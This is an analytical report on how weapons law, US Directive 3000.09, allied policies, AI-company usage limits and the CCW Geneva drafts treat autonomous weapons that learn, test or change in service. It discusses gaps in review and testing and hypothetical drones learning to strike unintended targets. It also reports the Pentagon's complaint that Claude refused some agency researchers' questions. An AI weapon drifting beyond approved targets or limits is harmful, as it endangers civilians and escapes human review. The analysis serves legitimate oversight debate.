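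The sources also differ on how large a change must be to require a new review. Buchan requires a "material" change, judged case by case. In his view, software that defends a country's computer networks needs a new review if engineers modify it to pursue attackers into the attackers' own networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. He rejects the idea that reviews should extend across a weapon's whole life, an approach Australia has adopted for autonomous weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Vestner and Borgesano borrow a similar test from a manual on cyber warfare. But they expect that some systems may need repeated reviews even during hostilities, and they want states to take extra care with systems that can learn. The ICRC reports that a Belgian officer cited a new accessory as a modification that can require a review.

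| Source | What requires a new review | Would retraining for tanks with tyres need one? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide | A modification to a weapon that has already passed review, or new evidence about its performance or effects | Yes, on a literal reading |
| US Army rule, in McKee and Colclough | A substantial change in intended use or anticipated effects | Unclear; they ask the Army to decide |
| Buchan | A material change | Only if the retraining materially changes what the weapon does |
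| Vestner and Borgesano | A significant change, but not a minor one that leaves the operational effects the same | Only if the effects change |

The answers in the last column are inferences, except for the Army's. Only testing can show whether the retraining is a minor change. It looks minor because the weapon will attack tanks as it did before, but the software might have learned that a large object covered in tyres is a target, which would endanger a lorry delivering tyres to a garage. A rule that exempts minor changes from legal review should therefore not exempt them from testing.

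McKee and Colclough's idea of approving a basic system could work this way. Headquarters might approve a drone that attacks only tanks, on condition that, in a standard set of test pictures, it mistakes no more than 1% of civilian vehicles, and no ambulances, for tanks. Engineers at the front could then retrain it in a few hours and run the test. If the new version passed, a local lawyer could approve it. If it failed, or if the engineers wanted to add another type of target, the decision would go back to headquarters.

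The local lawyer would have to compare each update with the version headquarters approved, not just with the previous update. Ten updates that each raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points would raise it from 1% to 4%, even if no single increase seemed important.

None of these tests suits a weapon that changes itself during a mission, because each works only if somebody knows about the change and can decide whether it matters before the weapon is used again.

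A change in the law can also require a new review of an existing weapon. According to both Buchan and the ICRC's guide, a state that joined a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to check its existing weapons against the new rules.

### Can a trial in combat come before the review?

Under the Test in Ukraine scheme, units at the front try out foreign products. The scheme's priorities include drones, missiles, ammunition and lasers, according to the Kyiv Independent. The newspaper quotes the minister Fedorov describing Ukraine's approach as "R&D on the battlefield".

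Article 36 seems to require a legal review before a weapon is first used against an enemy, even if another review follows before adoption. The article requires states to determine whether a weapon's "employment" would be unlawful, and a unit that fires a prototype at enemy soldiers is employing it. The rules on attacks apply to that shot just as they would if the army had bought 10,000 of the weapons. A company might still argue that such a trial is part of development, so a full review can wait until Ukraine decides whether to adopt the weapon. Buchan's view that early reviews can be less intensive seems to give this argument some support.

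Captured weapons are a useful comparison, because an army that picks up an enemy's rocket launcher has neither developed nor bought it. The Lieber Institute's *Captured Enemy Weapons* still concludes that Article 36 arguably requires a review before the army fields it. An urgent review can be quick. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* says it need not involve much paperwork but must be systematic, meet a minimum standard and take place at a high level of authority. This last condition is hard to reconcile with leaving reviews to lawyers in combat units. McKee and Colclough would keep final approval at a higher level but let it come later, as the weapon matures, so units might fire the weapon before it has final approval.

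Ukraine has the duty to review a foreign product for use at the front and cannot simply accept the manufacturer's opinion. The manufacturer's own government may also have to examine the product. Buchan thinks that a government "studies" a weapon under Article 36 when it scrutinises the weapon to meet its legal obligations, for instance when deciding on an export licence. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's New Voluntary Report on the Implementation of IHL* describes Ukraine's voluntary report on humanitarian law, which addresses the review of new weapons. This suggests that Ukraine takes the duty seriously, but it does not establish that lawyers examine every product before a unit tries it.

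A review before a combat trial also needs evidence from earlier tests. An article in The Conversation says that most of the new weapon technology sent to Ukraine had been through controlled tests or computer simulations, and that armed forces generally complete their own checks before trying weapons in combat. It warns that using untested technology could be unlawful. Combat will still reveal things that earlier tests missed, and the ICRC's guide calls for another review when there is new evidence about a weapon's performance or effects.

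Legal review covers a weapon that explores in combat only if reviewers have already approved every action it can try, such as any aim correction within two degrees. Otherwise, the weapon may try an action before lawyers have reviewed it, which Article 36 was written to prevent.

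## What limits do governments and AI companies set themselves?

A weapon that passes its legal review may still need other permissions. Some governments have rules that go beyond the law of war, and companies that sell AI models restrict how buyers may use them. Most of these limits apply to building or using a weapon, not to early research. The governments and companies that set them can usually change them.

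### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research official. According to Breaking Defense, a programme reaches the first review only when it is about to leave the science and technology stage. So a laboratory could let the software for a drone that hunts missile launchers experiment in simulation for years without asking any of these officials.

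Many weapons are exempt from both reviews. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against incoming missiles or drones. They also cover supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and autonomous systems that use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. The directive does not apply to mines or cyber weapons at all.

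None of these exemptions depends on whether the weapon learns. A ship's gun that kept learning in service would be exempt as long as a sailor supervised it and it fired only at objects. The drone that hunts launchers would need both reviews even if its software never changed. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's design and testing standards, and officials must document why an exemption applies.

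People in the armed forces have sometimes misunderstood these rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, describes an army colonel working on defences against drones who believed the policy forbade a use of autonomy that it in fact exempted from senior review.

The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Testing a detection system only on Marines who walk normally towards it would not meet that standard. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get input from an operator.

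Under American policy, the armed services must test any change made to a weapon after its first operational tests. This includes changes caused by machine learning, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. The weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval.

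If engineers retrained a drone to recognise tanks covered in tyres, they would have to test it again. They would need a new senior review only if the first approval did not allow for such changes. CSIS had asked the Pentagon to define how senior reviews would handle retraining. The 2023 wording sets a criterion, but officials still have to decide what counts as a substantial difference.

The retesting rule is much harder to meet for a weapon that learns in combat. If a drone updated itself every night and the tests took two days, it would always be running software that nobody had finished testing. The directive does not ban such a drone, but it is difficult to see how it could meet the rule unless engineers had already tested the whole range of changes it could make.

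### How often do officials use the reviews?

Breaking Defense reports that the deputy secretary of defense can waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping these waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

It is unclear how much effect the reviews have. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through one. This could mean that no programme had met the conditions for a review, or that any that had was given a waiver (Breaking Defense, 2023). After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). They were still saying little in June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026).

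Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of approved weapons could help an enemy prepare for them. But the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming any weapon. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the process is strict or almost never applies.

### The overdue update

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to produce it and requires a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy has never had a fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

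The memorandum argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors went ahead. It calls for "rapid experimentation" and the removal of unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires testing and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. Officials are to propose standard test methods and plan a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. Such a range could make sealed testing cheaper for companies that cannot afford their own.

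Critics doubt that speed and caution will get equal attention. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon whether 90 days left enough time to analyse the risk of autonomous weapons attacking American troops. He also warned that an adversary could trigger incidents by manipulating systems that the armed forces had fielded too hastily. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, described the memorandum as removing guardrails. That may prove right, but for autonomous weapons it depends mostly on a text that nobody outside the government seems to have read.

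In April 2026 the US armed forces revised their manual on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a report by Bloomberg, which obtained the manual. The manual forecasts a move from systems in which a human initiates each action to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns against relying too much on AI without oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current systems, so this does not contradict the manual's forecast.

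Congress could make the reviews harder to abolish by writing the existing process into law. A defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would do this, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require that operators can stop a weapon, that the weapon records how it selected its targets, and that the Pentagon collects reports of failures and near misses. But the bill also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

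The House version lets the Pentagon decide much more. Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain, but they may have improved since the November elections. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Jack Reed, whose own bill supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the committee from January.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 so that the services buying the weapons would not make the final judgment on their own tests. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and for collecting data after they enter service.

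In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said the office had taken on redundant work that the law did not require, and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year and help weapons reach soldiers faster. Reed replied that the smaller office might not be able to oversee critical programmes properly. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate bill would make the same office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons function as expected.

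The military services run most of the trials themselves, so a smaller office mainly loses the ability to question how they designed the trials and what they left out.

The strongest official argument for speed concerns defence against drones. In a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the danger of delay as well as the danger of using a new system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes the memorandum's main provisions. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials can give temporary approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.

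A spokesperson said the task force in charge would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). This is a fair point about an interceptor that shoots at drones over a base, since soldiers can die while it awaits approval, but it is a weaker reason to hurry a weapon that searches for vehicles near civilians. And if an interceptor's software learns, someone has to examine the change to know whether it is material.

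Hegseth also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the planners are designing a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. The Senate bill proposes a similar command with authority to run its own operational tests. That could speed up trials, but the organisation most eager to field a weapon would also judge whether it was ready.

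A report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, shows that military AI projects can fail to follow rules that aren't binding. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials from ten military AI projects. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo, which the GAO's review director said was not a binding instruction. In February, the group that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

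The ten projects are a small part of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so their results are weak evidence about the average project. Still, a weapon whose software changes after fielding depends heavily on monitoring, and three of the ten officials could not say whether there would be any.

### Britain, France, China and Russia

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all military AI, from logistics software to weapons, and puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The principles concern the effect on people, human responsibility, understanding of the system, bias and harm, and reliability. Each defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Teams assess the ethical risk of their projects, and the riskiest go to top officials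 or ministers.

Under the American directive, a weapon's type and purpose mainly determine who must approve it, while the British one bases this on how much could go wrong. A program that recommends targets, for example, would need no senior review as an autonomous weapon in the United States, because it isn't a weapon, but British officials could still classify it as high-risk. However, two British teams might judge the same risk differently, whereas it is usually easier to establish a weapon's purpose, such as whether it defends a crewed ship.

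JSP 936 is internal policy, so a government can rewrite it without a vote in Parliament. Britain has also said it opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The phrase gives officials about as much room for interpretation as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

France comes closer to a rule about learning itself. In April 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised France to renounce lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules, particularly for engaging targets, without any assessment by a commander. It accepted partly autonomous weapons that stay within limits set by commanders. It also wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against an enemy's autonomous weapons. The committee's advice would rule out a drone that taught itself to attack a new kind of vehicle,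 but probably not a gun that corrected its aim by up to two degrees. The government can reject this advice.

Neither China nor Russia has published a procedure as detailed as Directive 3000.09. China says in its public papers on military AI that weapons should remain under human control, without explaining who reviews them or what tests they must pass. Russian diplomats have referred to a 2022 defence-ministry concept on weapons that use AI. Russia has probably fielded the V2U, a drone that seems to choose its own targets, which suggests that any Russian limit allows a good deal of autonomy.

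The White House memorandum claims that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no evidence. A country might have strict internal rules that it keeps secret, though such rules would do little to reassure rivals, who cannot check that they exist.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that companies supplying AI models to the Pentagon must accept "any lawful use" of them. The American AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon used on classified networks, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

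Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical for national defence but that today's most advanced AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Although the company refused deployment, he said it had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted. The dispute concerned a possible future use, since the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

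The Pentagon's main argument was that soldiers cannot depend on software whose supplier might object in the middle of an operation. It pointed out that Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) summarises this evidence. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Both sides were in effect worried about reliability, since Anthropic feared that a model would attack when it should not and the Pentagon feared that it would refuse when soldiers needed it.

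After negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using its products in military work. He formally designated the company on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

- On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on the first law. It found that the designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. It issued a permanent injunction.
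- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law covers a supplier whose product might fail the government in an operation, even if the supplier has no hostile motive.

The second designation stayed in force despite the California ruling. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the Washington court agreed that the Pentagon had skipped legally required steps before the designation, but considered the error harmless. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates.

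In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported Anthropic, writing that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

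On 18 November the government urged the court not to rehear Anthropic's case, saying the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No later step had been reported by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a prediction.

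In both rulings, the judges were deciding how much power the government has over its suppliers. They did not decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Tests could help to answer that question, but only for the version of the model and the task tested.

The former officials are probably right that the Washington ruling will discourage other companies from insisting on limits. The Pentagon also has a reasonable point, because a company that can block one use could block others, and voters cannot remove its executives. As a compromise, the two sides could agree on a test in advance and forbid the use until the model passed it. They would still have to agree on who ran the test.

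### What OpenAI and Google allow

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, as Anthropic's negotiations were collapsing. The contract terms OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its system for all lawful purposes, but bar the Pentagon from using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. They also refer to the testing that Directive 3000.09 requires.

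This limit is much narrower than Anthropic's. The 2023 directive does not require a human to approve every shot, and it allows senior officials to approve a fully autonomous weapon. OpenAI has said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not loosen the contract.

OpenAI also said that it would provide its models only through the cloud. This may restrict weapons more than the wording about human control does, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre. Cloud-only access would not stop an army from using the model to plan the drone's mission before launch. OpenAI's general usage policy is stricter for ordinary customers and forbids them to use its products to develop or use weapons.

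Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. It removed the promise in February 2025, and did not need approval from any court or government to do so. Its current principles commit it to human oversight, testing and respect for international law, but do not rule out weapons.

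### Who can waive each limit?

For an American weapon, the answer depends on the stage.

| Stage | Limit | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Early research and simulation | No senior review under Directive 3000.09 | No waiver needed |
| Formal development | First senior review, unless exempt | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Testing | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | The Pentagon, by revising the directive |
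| Fielding | Second senior review, unless exempt | The deputy secretary, for urgent military need |
| Use of a company's model | The terms of the contract | The company and the Pentagon, by agreement |

Commanders in the field cannot waive the Pentagon's reviews, as the deputy secretary can. Under the directive, they need specific approval to modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. Without that approval, a captain could not lawfully switch a supervised base-defence gun to attacking vehicles beyond the fence. Even the deputy secretary cannot waive the law of war, which applies to every attack, however urgent the need.

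The testing requirements are also easy to weaken without a formal waiver. The directive requires "rigorous" tests but sets no number of trials or maximum failure rate. A programme short of time could run 300 trials instead of 3,000 and still call them rigorous, although if no trial failed, the upper bound on the system's failure rate would be 1% instead of 0.1%. If the independent testing office has too few people to object, each approval rests on less evidence even though the rule hasn't changed.

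The White House memorandum says that no supplier should be able to block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend, and it tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency that wants to keep such a company needs an exception. The exception can last no more than a year, and the agency head must report it to the president's advisers within 30 days. If a company refuses to let its models control weapons, an official could therefore need special permission to keep buying from it.

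## How do the international talks treat learning, testing and deployment?

Many states want an international agreement on autonomous weapons because a government's own rules don't bind its rivals. They have discussed one mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text that the other 127 support.

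Most of the texts from these talks concern how armed forces use autonomous weapons. Several also deal with testing, and a few with weapons that learn in service. None would stop a laboratory from training a weapon's software by trial and error in simulation.

### From China's 2018 paper to the 2023 declaration

In a position paper of April 2018, China included learning in its definition of the weapons it thought the talks should address. It listed five features: the weapons are lethal, they carry out their whole task without human intervention, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they evolve, meaning that they learn from their surroundings and extend their abilities beyond what people expected. That month China's delegation supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them.

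If a weapon must have all five features, this definition covers almost no weapons. The V2U, the Russian drone that probably selects its own targets, reportedly carries a network that engineers trained beforehand, so it does not evolve. A manufacturer could also put a weapon outside the definition by adding a reliable off switch. The ban would have applied only to use, so a country could have kept building and experimenting with weapons it had promised never to use.

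According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, the CCW's parties adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, and the expert group was still drawing on them years later. The principles affirm that humanitarian law applies to the development and use of autonomous weapons. They also restate the duty to review new weapons, and they make risk assessment part of design, development, testing and deployment.

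The group's 2019 report is more specific. A Russian diplomat read the relevant passage aloud in September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript. The passage requires states to consider, at each of those four stages, the risk of civilian casualties and precautions to reduce it. They should also consider other risks as appropriate, including losing control of the system. A team planning to let a drone explore on a range would therefore have to consider what happens if the drone leaves it, but the passage sets no condition that would stop the trial.

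The group addressed deployment again in its 2023 report. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, it concluded that states must not deploy weapons that cannot comply with international law.

Also in 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries, but not Russia or China, have endorsed. The declaration, which is not binding, says that states should test military AI rigorously throughout its life. If a system keeps learning or updating itself in service, they should also make sure, for example by monitoring it, that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.

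The declaration thus allows weapons to learn in service and relies on people to monitor them for problems. If learning made a drone worse at recognising civilians, monitoring would reveal this only if the army regarded the recognition software as a safety feature and somebody compared what the drone recognised with what was really there.

A summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026 attracted less support. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed a non-binding set of principles that included thorough testing, but the United States and China did not.

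### A clause about machine learning

From 2024 the Geneva group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised after each round of talks. The version that CCW GGE LAWS issued on 18 December 2025 contains the group's most direct provision on learning. Under this provision, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". It expressly covers changes made through "real-time machine learning".

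This limits what learning in service may change but does not ban it, and "mission parameters" is not defined. A nearby clause gives some idea of what the term could mean, because it would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. For example, a commander might allow the drone that hunts missile launchers to make up to five attacks, on launchers only, over two hours and inside a square ten kilometres wide.

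If the drone began searching far outside the square without asking, it would clearly break the rule. Small changes are harder to judge because the draft does not specify how large a "significant" change is. If the drone enlarged its search area by 1% on each of 30 missions, the area would grow by about 35%, although no single step looked important. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports objections to the word "significantly". If it were deleted, the ship's gun that learns to correct its aim might need a person's approval even for a correction of a tenth of a degree. States could avoid both problems by setting a numerical limit for each weapon and measuring every change from the original setting.

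A more serious gap is that the rule may not cover changes in what the drone recognises as a target. In the decoy example, a drone given high scores for causing large fires could learn to attack fuel tankers. Its orders would still be to attack launchers, so its mission parameters would be the same on paper. Only the software's way of telling a launcher from a tanker would have changed. Governments could disagree about whether this breaks the rule.

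The clause also doesn't restrict exploration. A drone can stay within its target type, area and time limit and still endanger people nearby by trying an unfamiliar angle of attack to learn from it. A cap on the number of engagements would help more. If a drone explores in 1% of its attacks and is allowed five, the chance of at least one exploratory attack is about 5%. But forty such drones could make 200 attacks, which raises the chance to about 87%, so a cap would have to apply to the whole group. The chair later left the number of engagements out of a revision. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt asked him to put it back, according to the United Nations transcript.

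Another part of the December text may restrict learning weapons more than the clause on machine learning does. It would prohibit the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC believes a weapon that keeps learning during an attack would probably fail this test. The prohibition is also firmer, because the clause on machine learning only covers what states "should" do. However, governments can disagree about whether a weapon's effects are foreseeable, and it is easier to check whether its software changed during a mission.

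### Testing, changes and unlawful weapons

Under the December draft, states should test what a weapon can and cannot do, including in realistic simulations, before deployment and afterwards as needed. The draft does not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate. Acheson also reports an objection that testing is only recommended. Stop Killer Robots wanted the whole list of such measures to become law, and asked the group to delete a phrase describing them as additional to states' legal obligations.

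Under the draft, states should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or that affect its expected results. The draft does not specify who or what makes the change, so it could cover a drone that had changed itself. On that reading, the drone that learned to attack tankers would need a new review even if its mission parameters were the same, though this review, like others in the field, could come too late.

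One clause went beyond use, providing that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. They could keep, acquire or transfer such weapons only for training and developing countermeasures, in the smallest number necessary, and would have to destroy them afterwards. Acheson reports that the chair traced this exception to the Convention on Cluster Munitions and that critics saw it as a loophole.

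The exception would have helped a country that needed to practise against an enemy's learning drones. It allows keeping, acquiring and transferring, but does not mention manufacturing. A country could therefore practise against a captured drone, but it is unclear whether it could build a copy, as Ukraine does with the Shahed.

The exception also suits hardware better than software, because a "minimum quantity" of a program that anybody can copy means very little.

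The manufacturing clause was still the closest the December draft came to limiting development. It would have applied only to weapons that no one could use lawfully under any circumstances, so it would not have covered a learning drone that was too unpredictable for a city but acceptable over open sea. It was also unclear whether the clause would have covered software that was still in a simulator and not yet installed in a weapon.

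### The draft of 3 September

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft final report in July 2026 and a revised one on the morning of 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left. In the revised draft, he deleted the paragraph on manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he told delegates that some states could not accept the word "shall" because it belongs in a treaty, and that replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He suggested that states could return to the subject in later negotiations.

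Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Cuba, Chile, Ireland, New Zealand and several others objected to the deletion or regretted it. Germany's ambassador said for the record that he still considered the subject part of any future negotiation but would not block the report over it. A speaker from Nottingham University proposed including at least a sentence saying that states should refrain from making or transferring weapons whose use the draft would prohibit.

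As this last suggestion shows, the deletion left a gap, because a state could accept that it must never use a certain type of weapon and still build thousands of them. The deletion matters much less for experiments, since the paragraph did not mention research and exempted work on countermeasures.

#### Reviewing changes

American diplomats could not accept the sub-paragraph on reviewing changes to existing weapons. Russia wanted to delete a sub-paragraph, apparently the same one. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, objected to the neighbouring clause on legal reviews because it repeats the wording of the Protocol's Article 36.

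The Pentagon's own policy already requires new tests, and sometimes a new senior review, after such changes. The disagreement with the United States therefore seems to be more about accepting an international rule than about whether reviewing changes is sensible.

Britain found a flaw in the wording, which would have required reviewers to decide whether a modification complied with humanitarian law. They ought to ask whether forces could still use the modified weapon lawfully, because a modification such as a new set of training pictures is neither lawful nor unlawful in itself.

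Brazil called the paragraph central and reminded delegates of alternative wording from the United States, which had earlier suggested referring to substantial changes in the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use a weapon. That wording would suit learning weapons fairly well. Under it, a drone that learned to aim further ahead of a moving vehicle would usually need no new review, while one that began to mistake ambulances for military trucks would.

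#### Predictability

Türkiye told the group that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and that nobody could guarantee it for a human operator either. It asked for a qualifier such as "adequately" or "reasonably". Pakistan replied that a weapon has to be predictable for people to anticipate its effects, though it was not seeking absolute predictability. Switzerland asked how an army could estimate the harm to civilians near a target if it could not predict what its weapon would do.

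So the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Designers could make a learning weapon adequately predictable by limiting what it can learn, as with the ship's gun. Without such a limit, "adequately predictable" has no clear meaning.

The United States preferred to delete the clause on predictability and reliability, and Israel supported the deletion. Israel particularly objected to the word "traceable" because it was unclear what standard the word would set. Pakistan answered that accountability depends on traceability. The Nottingham speaker defined traceability as recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct what happened. Such records would be especially useful for a weapon that learns, since investigators would need to know which version of its software was running when it fired.

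The September draft kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but no longer required weapons to be "explainable". Chile, Peru, Austria, Pakistan and Stop Killer Robots were among those who regretted the change.

#### Design and development

Russia proposed deleting a paragraph that required states to take the other rules into account during design and development, because it considered the paragraph redundant. Brazil called design the most critical phase, because decisions made then determine whether anyone can follow the rules later. Pakistan thought that delegations could accept some repetition. Mexico was willing to add the study of weapons to the paragraph, which would have covered early research.

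Russia wanted the group to adopt the 2019 passage on risks during design, development, testing and deployment, so it was not trying to remove every mention of development. South Korea thought that passage could replace the disputed paragraph. This would have added references to testing and loss of control, but removed the requirement that engineers design for specific rules, including the one on machine learning.

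| Subject | December 2025 text | Draft of 3 September 2026 | What it would affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a weapon makes to its mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Kept, apparently with "material" as the measure of a change | Learning in service |
| Testing | Should include realistic simulations | Kept; Russia proposed a shorter version | Testing, which it encourages |
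| Changes to a weapon | Review if they significantly affect targeting or effects | Kept, but the United States could not accept it | Use of an altered weapon |
| Weapons that cannot be used lawfully | No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer, with an exception for training and countermeasures | Deleted | Production and possession |
| Predictability | No use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Kept; a separate clause on predictability and reliability was in dispute | Use |
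| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | Kept, with references to specific paragraphs | Design |

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The third column describes the draft that the chair and delegates discussed the day before, so the adopted wording may differ. States had apparently dropped or merged two more paragraphs by the last evening, judging by the paragraph numbers in a statement Türkiye made then. Austria later complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

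### How much human control?

Before the September session, many states wanted the text to require "human judgement and control". The United States opposed such wording in 2025 and 2026. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American representatives argued that existing law does not require this standard and that it could restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

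The chair's compromise was "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene meaningfully.

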